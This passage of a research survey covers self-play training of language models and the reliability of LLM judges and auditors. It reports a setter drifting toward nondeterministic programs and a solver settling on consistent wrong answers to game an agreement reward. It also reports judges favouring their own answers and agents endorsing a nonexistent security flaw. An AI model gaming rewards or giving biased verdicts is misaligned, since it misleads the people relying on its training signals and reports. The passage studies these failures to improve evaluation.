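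2. The system checks the bug by running the tests. Enough tests must pass on the original code and fail on the altered code, and some of the failures must disappear once the tests are weaker. If the setter changed several files, restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every change contributes to the bug.
3. The solver receives the broken code and the test changes in reverse, which show what the code should do. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the original tests and −1 otherwise. The system deletes the project's history first, so the solver can't look up the original code.
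4. A failed repair can become a new problem, since it leaves the code broken in a different and perhaps more natural way.

The setter loses 1 point for a bug that fails the checks and 0.8 points for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs. For any other bug, the setter scores $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that repair it. The setter therefore gains about 0.78 points for a bug that one attempt in eight repairs, and loses points for a bug that the solver repairs more than about 56 percent of the time.

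Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 more complex ones. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on the same projects with human-written descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks include problem descriptions in ordinary language, which were absent from the self-play training.

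However, performance hardly changed when Wei and colleagues rewarded the setter only for passing the checks and not for difficulty. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy and carries too little information about what makes a bug hard. The instructions to the setter mattered more. When told simply to introduce bugs, the setter made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. The solver learned most when the setter removed large pieces of code or undid past changes to the project.

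Keeping the setter active during training still helped. A solver that practised only on bugs from earlier self-play did worse than a model that kept writing new bugs. The new bugs may not account for the whole difference, because the second model also trained on planting bugs, which requires it to understand the project and its tests.

### Filtering the problems matters more than the reward

If the checks were mainly responsible for the results in the software game, removing them should do more damage than changing the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The setter wrote Python programs, and the solver predicted their output. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any response in a readable format could enter.

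The researchers also varied both rewards. They rewarded the solver either for producing the true output or for self-consistency, the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The setter's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the setter had claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved after training. Before training, the share was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the artificial language. A dash marks a combination they didn't run.

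| Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Correctness | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

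Training was stable under every reward tested when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it, even when both players' rewards used the true output. In the artificial language, the solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting level without the filter, because the language itself rules out ambiguous programs. Training a question-setter against a solver therefore requires either a filter or an environment that guarantees well-defined problems.

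The Python runs failed in two ways. When the solver's reward depended on the true output, the setter drifted towards programs whose output varied between runs, such as one that can print an unordered set of words in a different order each time. The solver's correctness then depended partly on luck, so the reward carried little information.

When the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, it learned to repeat the same answer across attempts. Suppose five of its 16 attempts at a question give 0, three give the right answer and the rest all differ. Each 0 gets a reward of 5/16 and each right answer gets 3/16, so training makes 0 more common. Once all 16 attempts give 0, they all get a reward of 1, which leaves no difference between them to learn from. SPIN also gets no training signal from two identical answers, but here the solver is stuck on a wrong answer. The gap between its self-consistency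 and its accuracy approached 1, the largest possible value, within about 200 steps.

Surprisingly, a solver rewarded only for agreement reached 0.67 with the filter on. One possible reason is that majority voting picks the most common answer, which can be right even when most attempts are wrong. Before training, 14 percent of attempts were right. At that rate, the right answer is the most common if every wrong answer accounts for less than 16 percent of the errors. If wrong answers to a well-defined program are usually more scattered than that, a reward for agreement would mostly favour correct answers, at least at first.

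Pu and colleagues weakened the filter by letting in a fraction of the programs that failed the check, using self-consistency for the solver and claimed outputs for the setter. Even a 5 percent leak widened the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, though test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20 percent leak, but it fell to 0.004 with a 40 percent leak. A broader average that included other tasks still looked normal at that point, so a researcher who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

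By the end of the strict run, the filter let fewer than 1 percent of the setter's proposals into the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the earlier ones. Relaxing the filter partway through did not help. A run that switched to a 5 percent leak after 150 strict steps had an accuracy of 0.48 by step 500, compared with 0.69 for a run that stayed strict. A run with the same leak from the start did much better than the one that switched, though the difference may partly reflect chance.

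### Why a setter that knows the truth can speed up the collapse

In the Python runs without a filter, the self-consistent solver collapsed faster when the setter's reward used the true output than when it used the setter's own claim, even though one would expect a setter with access to true outputs to steady the solver. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation starts with the kind of program each setter writes. A reward based on true outputs leads the setter to concentrate on clean programs with definite answers. The solver's attempts at such a program can easily settle on the same answer, so its reward for agreement rises quickly. That reward is the same whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The setter's knowledge affects which problems the solver gets but never corrects its answers, and on these problems the solver's attempts quickly agree on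 wrong answers. Messier problems would slow this down by scattering the answers.

The setter's reward probably adds to the effect. It equals the solver's true failure rate, so it rises as the solver settles on wrong answers, and training favours more problems of the same kind. The same pair of rewards reached 0.67 in Python with the filter on, so the combination is dangerous only without a filter.

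There is less evidence for this explanation than for the filter. Pu and colleagues also say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks leading to collapse fastest. In the artificial language, the run whose setter used true outputs ended at 0.38, well above the 0.18 for the run whose setter used claimed outputs.

### Different wording, same problem

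A filter can ensure that each problem is valid and still admit the same problem many times. Li, He and colleagues found that as R-Zero trained, its questions increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly required the same reasoning. R-Zero's penalty for repetition, which compares only the wording of questions within one batch, fell over the same period, wrongly suggesting that variety was growing.

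For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs, and another might describe 20 vehicles, some motorbikes and some cars, with 56 wheels. The questions share few words, but both require solving $x+y=20$ and $2x+4y=56$, so a solver that can do one gains little from the other.

R-Diverse, the system built by Li, He and colleagues, has another model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compares the programs. It also keeps a memory of all earlier rounds and penalises a new question by

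$$0.5\,[\text{highest similarity}-0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[\text{average similarity}-0.25]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. If the closest old question has a similarity of 0.8 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20. In the version of R-Zero's reward that they use, the maximum is 0.5, so this takes away at least two fifths of what the question could earn.

After three rounds, R-Diverse's mathematics average was 1.6 points above R-Zero's on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points above on the 8-billion one. The larger difference was that R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three rounds, while R-Diverse kept improving for five, reaching 52.6 on the smaller model and 56.5 on the larger. R-Diverse also reused old questions in training, so the new penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

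The stagnation can begin even earlier. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran an R-Zero game for five rounds and found that nearly all of the setter's loss of useful variety happened between the first and second rounds. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average difficulty of its questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 between those rounds and then levelled off. Standard measures of wording did not show the change.

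Their remedy is to block a random 15 or 25 percent of the tokens in the setter's vocabulary for each batch, apart from those needed for the format. A setter that has learned to repeat one template then has to word it differently, and it can't rely on a fixed substitute because the next batch blocks different tokens. Sampling more randomly instead of blocking tokens failed before the first round ended, because the setter could no longer produce enough valid questions.

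On Qwen3-8B, blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the solver's average from 39.4 under ordinary R-Zero training to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so five rounds of ordinary training had added only half a point. About 70 percent of the 4.4-point gain from blocking came from AMC and AIME 2025, two small sets of competition problems on which scores varied considerably between the three runs. On Qwen3-4B, blocking 15 percent raised the average by one point and blocking 25 percent lowered it by 1.8 points, so the right amount seems to depend on the model.

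Training the setter may itself reduce variety. Chae and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's choice of next token, which is low when the model strongly favors one token. Entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, but it stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter model when the researchers stopped training it as a setter. They suggest that updates from both roles put twice the pressure on the same parameters. They also found that the model's entropy was higher when it set problems than when it solved them.

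Freezing the setter doesn't seem to be a solution, at least in PasoDoble, where the players are separate models. Compared with training it, freezing the setter lowered the average score of each of the six Qwen models by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The solvers still kept between about half and nine tenths of their gains over the fine-tuned models they started from, so much of the benefit came from practising on a fixed setter's questions.

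## How can one tell that a reported weakness is real?

Wrong verdicts train a setter to produce bad problems and lead an examiner to report weaknesses the target doesn't have. Such false reports can do harm. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

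A reported weakness can be false in two ways. The judge may have marked correct answers as wrong, or the failures may be real but the pattern the examiner identified in them may be a coincidence.

### What each kind of verdict can get wrong

The table lists five sources of a verdict, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source of the verdict | Errors it can miss | False alarms it can raise |
|---|---|---|
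| Executed code or a formal proof | Cases the tests don't cover, or a theorem that doesn't express what its author meant | A faulty test |
| A human answer | Mistakes that people also make or overlook | A wrong or incomplete answer key |
| A stronger model's reference answer | Mistakes the two models share | A wrong reference answer |
| Contradiction between answers | False answers that agree with each other | A true claim that conflicts with a later false answer |
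| Majority vote | Mistakes that most of the voters make | A right answer that most of the voters reject |

The first way to check a reported weakness is to run code, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it only settles what the test measures. Agarwal spent 31 days using language-model agents to look for bugs, mostly in security software. One test detected a value that it had computed itself, and so seemed to confirm that the encryption library wolfSSL leaked secret data.

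Majority vote comes last because voters trained on similar data can share a mistake. In another encryption library, OpenSSL, the agents reported a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the program responded. All ten agents assigned to review the report confirmed it, and Agarwal counts more than 80 agents altogether that endorsed it. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that should have differed were identical, so the flaw did not exist. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about what happens when an altered message passes an early check.

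A unanimous vote can also reject a real bug. The agents dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent with a different assignment found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These cases come from one person's work, written up afterwards, so they don't show how often votes fail.

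The table's order also depends on the task. No program can decide whether an explanation of biodiversity is clear, and a careless annotator may be less reliable than a strong model on a hard mathematics problem.

### How people rated AutoDetect's judge

AutoDetect's verdicts depend on a stronger model's reference answers. To check them, Cheng and colleagues drew 150 items from the searches, 50 for each task, and had three annotators rate every item independently.

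| What the annotators rated | Positive ratings (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the question reasonable? | 98.0 | 0.493 |
| Is GPT-4's label for the target's answer right? | 88.7 | 0.472 |
| Is GPT-4's reference answer correct? | 87.3 | 0.439 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far the annotators agreed with one another beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P$ is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the values here are moderate. If 88.7 percent is the average over all the annotators' ratings, then $P_e=0.887^2+0.113^2\approx0.80$, and a kappa of 0.472 implies that $P$ is about 0.89. Two annotators would then have disagreed with each other on about 11 percent of the labels, which is roughly how often they rejected GPT-4's label. Some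 of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements among people about what counts as a correct answer.

The annotators could also have been too lenient. They saw GPT-4's label before rating it and were allowed to consult its written analysis. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a similar audit of a model that labelled passages of text. The rater was supposed to judge each passage by its content alone but also read the model's reasons, and the researchers warn that this may have biased the rater towards the model's view.

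The 88.7 percent agreement rate is based on only 150 items, so it has a margin of error of about five points either way. More importantly, Cheng and colleagues don't report it separately for answers that GPT-4 marked as wrong and answers that it passed, so one can't tell from it how many of the reported failures are real.

### Why a fairly accurate judge can be mostly wrong about failures

Suppose a target gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge misclassifies 11.3 percent of the wrong answers and 11.3 percent of the right ones. The judge then flags about 89 of the wrong answers and about 102 of the 900 right ones. These flagged answers make up 19.0 percent of the total, and only 47 percent of them are real failures.

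The result depends heavily on how good the target is. With the same judge, the figures would be:

| Answers that are really wrong (%) | Answers flagged (%) | Flags that are real failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.2 | 29 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 47 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 77 |
| 70 | 65.5 | 95 |

A judge that works well on a weak model can be misleading on a strong one, because a strong model gives many more right answers that the judge could mistakenly mark as wrong.

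AutoDetect's own results contradict, in at least one case, the assumption that the judge errs equally in both directions. If GPT-4 flagged 11.3 percent of right answers, even a perfect model should have an identification success rate (ISR) of at least 11.3 percent. Yet Llama3-70b-Instruct had an ISR of 10.2 percent on instruction following, and 4.3 percent in one category within it. Unless sampling error explains the gap, GPT-4 must have flagged a smaller share of right answers there. If that share was 4 percent and everything else stayed as before, 71 percent of the flags would be real.

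Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring the two error rates separately on answers that people have labelled. Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and $a$ the share of right answers that it flags. Their correction, which dates from a 1978 method for medical screening tests, then estimates the true share of wrong answers as

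$$\frac{\text{share flagged}-a}{d-a}.$$

With the symmetric rates, 19.0 percent flagged gives $(0.190-0.113)/(0.887-0.113)$, or about 10 percent, as expected. The 10.2 percent for Llama3-70b-Instruct gives −1.4 percent. A negative result is impossible, which confirms that the assumed rates don't fit.

The correction needs a lot of human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge catches 70 percent of wrong answers and passes 90 percent of right ones, and it takes about 200 labels to narrow the uncertainty to ten percentage points. When they tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, the average 95 percent intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they considered on that benchmark was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone.

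The method also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. This assumption can fail when the judge compares two models. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the old version of a system is correct 63 percent of the time and the new version 65 percent. The judge passes 90 percent of the old version's correct answers but only 87 percent of the new version's, and it flags 95 percent of wrong answers from both. The judged score therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, and a larger test would only measure this false decline more precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both models with one shared set of error rates can also bias the comparison.

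An adaptive search can drift towards questions on which the judge is unreliable. AutoDetect's Questioner, for example, looks for low scores, and a false alarm produces a low score just as a real failure does. People therefore need to label some answers from the search itself. They might find errors like those reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), where language models that rejected correct code often invented requirements, cited extreme inputs that the task didn't cover or predicted crashes without evidence.

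### How a pattern can appear by chance

Even if every failure is real, an examiner that tests enough explanations will find one that seems to fit by chance. Suppose it tests 20 independent properties of the questions, such as length or subject, and none has any effect. If each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to deal with this. JANUS checks a list of explanations that an auditor or another system has proposed, and doesn't look for explanations itself.

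1. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the test questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, JANUS calculates the *lift* on the discovery set, which is the error rate on questions that have the property minus the error rate on those that don't.
3. It then creates *decoys* by shuffling the yes and no labels of a property among the questions. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original but no real connection to the errors, so its lift arises by chance.
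4. JANUS picks the lowest threshold for the size of the lift at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10 percent.
5. It recalculates the lift of each surviving property on the holdout set, and reports the property only if the lift has the same sign and is at least ten percentage points. Both groups must also contain enough questions.

If there are $L$ properties and $K$ decoys, and a threshold lets through $R$ properties and $D$ decoys, the estimate in step 4 is

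$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}.$$

Suppose an audit tests ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and eight decoys pass. Since 4 percent of the decoys passed, about 0.4 of the ten properties would be expected to pass by chance. That is about 7 percent of the six that passed, so the threshold is acceptable. If 15 decoys had passed, the estimate would be 12.5 percent and JANUS would need another threshold.

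Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS where they knew what it should find. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 documents with linked tables and asked it for renewal codes. In one case, the model had to look up a project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code, but it answered with the vendor's name. Across 160 questions, the model got 65 percent wrong among those that needed three lookups and 7.5 percent wrong among those that needed one.

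JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved the long chain of lookups, alone or combined with another property, so they probably reflect a single weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the rows needed were near the ends of the tables. Counting each pattern as a separate weakness would overstate the number of weaknesses found.

On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed no weaknesses. SliceLine, which searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found some, including one in LongBench v2 with an error rate of 93 percent. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how easily a pattern can disappear. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one exceeded the threshold set by the decoys, and its lift fell from 36 points to 5 on the holdout questions.

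The model may have had weaknesses on these benchmarks even though no patterns were confirmed. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time. For JANUS to detect a difference about 80 percent of the time, it had to be 36 or 37 points in two of the three setups and 46 or 47 in the third, which was based on LongBench v2.

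The decoys also had no clear advantage over standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for testing many hypotheses at once, selected the same six patterns with the same 10 percent target. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 2.6 to 8.5 percent of audits, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 percent for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the highest rate to under 4 percent. The holdout questions and the comparison with chance therefore seem to matter more than the method of estimating chance.

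An examiner that reads only failures can't compare how often the model fails with and without a given feature. If 80 percent of the questions contain long texts and length makes no difference, about 80 percent of the failures will still contain long texts.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Another way to test an auditor is to give it some models with known flaws and some without. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit statistical models that predict a patient's risk of death or disability after a stroke.

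Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. Each flawed copy either predicted too low a risk for some group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or changed its prediction abruptly at an arbitrary value of a measurement such as blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could get predictions for any patients it made up, but couldn't see the models' inner workings. The prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the reports in advance, and a program applied them.

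GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 cases, and the 95 percent interval is 80 to 99 percent. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of the established risk factors.

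The auditor also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, or 88 percent, compared with at least 96 percent of runs on flawed models. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the fact that an audit lists a problem is almost no evidence of a planted flaw. On average, the auditor listed more problems per run for clean models than for flawed ones, 17.3 compared with 10.0.

Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60 percent) failed the test Liu and Yang had set, but most of those 655 weren't invented. When Liu and Yang looked more closely, they found that 412 described real effects that were too small to pass, and another 79 held for at least 5 percent of the patients. The program could not find the remaining 164, or 15 percent of all the checkable reports, in the models at all.

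The order of the list was more informative. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. On clean models, the first problem passed the program's check in 6 of 24 runs. Checking only the first problem with the program would therefore give a positive result in at least 94 percent of audits of flawed models and 25 percent of audits of clean ones, a ratio of almost 4.

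In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the same researchers had obtained a cleaner result with networks trained on simulated patients. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship, and it found a group with falsely low risk in all six runs on a network that had one. But simulated data lack many irregularities of real patient data. The study also used a narrower rule for false alarms, counting only strong effects at the two places where a relationship might have been planted. An auditor's record on simple test cases may therefore be a poor guide to how many false or trivial problems it will report on a real system.

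Clean controls and the need to check each reported problem should carry over to audits of language models. Without the eight clean models, the audit would have looked like an almost complete success. The 96 percent is less likely to carry over. The stroke models took 25 inputs and returned one number, so the auditor could change one input at a time and measure the exact effect. A language model accepts any text, its answers can vary between attempts, and someone has to decide whether they are right. The planted flaws were also large and of kinds the prompt had described, whereas nobody can list all the kinds of weakness a language model might have. And no language model is free of weaknesses, so none can serve as the clean control.

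### What a sound weakness report needs

Testing a weakness that an examiner has proposed requires new questions, written without reference to the target's scores, and similar questions without the suspected difficulty for comparison. AutoDetect's seed questions meet part of this requirement, but five per topic are too few. A model that fails 20 percent of questions on every topic has a 26 percent chance of failing at least two of the five on any given topic.

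Researchers can use individual answers, instead of whole models, as clean controls. They can mix in answers that a program or several experts have confirmed as correct and count how many the judge flags. If it flags none of 100, its false-alarm rate on answers of that kind is probably below 3 percent. The control answers should come from questions like those in the search, because a judge that never misjudges simple arithmetic may still misjudge answers to an instruction with five conditions.

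The judge should be independent of the examiner. In AutoDetect, GPT-4 had both roles, so one misunderstanding could affect the questions, the reference answers and the scores. A judge may also favour its own outputs. Where the task allows it, running code is a better check than asking another model. People who check the verdicts should rate the answers before they see the judge's label. They should also rate a separate sample of flagged answers, since that directly measures how many of the reported failures are real.

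Repeated runs show which findings were due to chance. If a target answers each question correctly nine times out of ten, a search over 1,000 questions will find about 100 failures, but the target would get about 90 of those right if asked again. The whole search needs repeating too, since a stable ISR, like the one in AutoDetect's repeated runs, doesn't mean that each reported weakness would appear again. Repetition can't reveal a weakness that the auditor misses every time, as GPT-6 Astra did with the same reversed risk factor in all three of its audits.

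## Do the two players need to be different models?

A critic or judge can miss an error for the same reason the generator made it. How likely this is depends partly on how closely the two players are related. The systems described so far use three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Shared knowledge | Shared errors | Shared style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model under two prompts | ChatGPT cross-examining itself | All | All, though a new prompt can bring out a different answer | All |
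| Two versions of one model | SPIN's old and new versions | Nearly all | Most, except where training has removed them | Most, unless training changes it |
| Two separately trained models | ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B | Much, since their training texts overlap | Some | Little, but more within one company's family of models |

Training two copies of a model for different roles changes how they behave but teaches them few new facts. Using separate copies can still help. In PasoDoble, two copies of a small Qwen model scored about three points higher than one copy that played both roles, perhaps because training for one role interfered with the other.

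### What one model can gain from a second role

A model's reply depends on all the text in its context, including its own earlier answer. If a new prompt leaves out that answer, or presents it as someone else's, the model can draw on knowledge that contradicts it.

Tsui's tests with planted errors show how large this effect can be. The simplest error was "The answer is 3" in response to 1 + 1. The table shows how often 14 models without extended reasoning then reached the right answer.

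| Source of the errors | Error in own reply (%) | Error in user's message (%) | Own reply, followed by "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| 1,313 school word problems with a planted error | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| 448 faulty solutions that language models had written | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89 percent of the gap on average, without a second role. Tsui traces the gap to training data. The median example in the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such reasoning examples shrank its gap by 76 percent. This would explain why the gap is small in reasoning models, which therefore have less to gain from a second role.

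In Tsui's comparison, moving the error also changes the task, because the model must reply to an error in the user's message but can stop after an error in its own reply. Chen, Su and colleagues avoided this by ending every version with the same request to audit the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected a false claim in 16.7 percent of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70.0 percent when it also appeared as a stored memory. Repeating the claim within the reasoning added only 6.7 percentage points, and a warning that earlier steps might be wrong did not help. In a small check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time, whatever its label.

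In those tests the original claim stayed in the model's reasoning, which may be why final answers hardly improved. In another test, Chen, Su and colleagues used problems the model could solve and put a false claim either in the model's own reasoning or outside it. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in its final answer about 83 percent of the time when it was in the reasoning, and at most 3.3 percent of the time when it came from outside. A second player might therefore help mostly because it starts without the first player's mistaken reasoning. But this protection is weak, since adding one sentence that told the model to trust the memory without checking it raised the rate from 3.3 percent to 70 percent.

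The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui's models caught few of these, even when the errors seemed to come from a user. For the errors they missed, the models may not have known the right answer, regardless of who seemed to have made the error.

A test closer to everyday use found only a small benefit from reviewing work in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). A model then reviewed each text, either in the session that had produced it or in a new one. The new session had an F1 score of 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for one review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7 percent, significantly worse than the review in the new session. An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer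 advantage over a single review, but that result came from the first of three runs.

### Do judges favour their own text?

One argument for using different models is that a judge may prefer answers it wrote itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), three models could tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to be better or worse at this, its preference for its own text rose or fell in proportion.

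But a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

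$$\Delta=P(\text{votes for its own bad answer})-P(\text{votes for another model's bad answer}).$$

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B had a 37.6 percent probability of voting for its own answer when it was worse, and about a 32.7 percent probability of voting for another model's worse answer, which leaves a self-preference of 4.9 points. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

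The remaining self-preference was sometimes large, as with Gemma-2-9B, which had 22.9 points on AlpacaEval. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was around zero up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This trend comes from one model family on one dataset, where three other language models decided which answers were worse, but it gives no reason to expect the bias to disappear in stronger judges.

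*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found that every judge ranked its own answers to a set of medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding names offers little protection. The effect can't be explained by a judge's own answers being better, because the outside judges ranked the same answers. But a judge could still rank its own answers too highly because it holds the false beliefs they are based on.

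For finding errors, the bigger problem is probably that both players lack the same knowledge. A model judging its own wrong answers is judging questions it failed, and Roytburg and colleagues found that judges were often fooled on such questions no matter where the answer came from. Switching to another model helps if that model can answer the question correctly. A related model may not even prevent favouritism, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

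### What a second model adds

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second model can detect errors that repeated sampling misses. The target model answered the same question ten times. A small language model then compared the answers in pairs and scored from 0 to 1 how far one implied the other. The target's disagreement with itself is $D_{\text{self}}=1-A_{\text{self}}$, where $A_{\text{self}}$ is the average of these scores.

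Many formulas turn such scores into a prediction of error. Xue and colleagues estimated how good any of them could be by training a neural network on the scores and the known errors. The best existing formulas did almost as well as the network, so there seemed to be little more to learn from how well the target's answers agree with each other. This limit applies to repeated answers to one question, not to cross-examination.

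They then put the same question to a second model, the verifier, ten times and compared its answers with the target's. The average disagreement between the two models is $D_{\text{cross}}$, and the combined score is a weighted average:

$$D=(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{cross}}.$$

Suppose the target answers "eight" all ten times when asked how many vertices an octahedron has, while the verifier answers "six" eight times and "eight" twice. Then $D_{\text{self}}=0$, so the target's own answers don't reveal the error. If the comparison model scores matching answers 1 and different ones 0, $D_{\text{cross}}=0.8$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the combined score is 0.4, high enough to distinguish this question from one on which both models consistently agree. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, this average came close to the best result a neural network could achieve using both sets of scores.

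A large verifier is expensive, so Xue and colleagues also designed a version that calls it only when the target's own answers are inconclusive:

1. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the answer.
2. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is above an upper threshold, the system marks the answer as an error.
3. If it falls between the two, the system calls the verifier, and $D_{\text{cross}}$ alone decides.

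Adding Llama-3-70B as a verifier raised the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one by 7 to 10 percentage points on three question sets. Calling the verifier on 40 to 49 percent of questions gave 70 percent of that gain. Getting 95 percent of the gain required calling it on 72 to 87 percent of questions, which saved only a modest number of calls.

The reason may be that the rule skips some of the cases where a second model would be most useful. In the octahedron example, $D_{\text{self}}$ is zero, so the system accepts the wrong answer without calling the verifier. The same would happen with all the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. With a limited budget, it might be better to also send the verifier a random sample of the confident answers.

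*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, August 2025) describes a method that compares single sentences instead of whole answers. The method rephrases a question in several ways and puts the versions to several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new response and gives a score of 0 if the response supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The method flags sentences based on a weighted average of these scores.

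On FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the factual errors, the method had an F1 of 65.1 for whole answers when the new responses came from several models. When they all came from Claude 4 Sonnet, F1 fell to 62.0, mainly because precision fell from 83.8 to 77.2 percent. The difference for single sentences was 0.7 points. These results don't show how much is lost when a model checks itself, because FELM dates from 2023 and Claude 4 Sonnet can't have written the original answers.

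### When different models make the same mistake

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share $q$ of all errors, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

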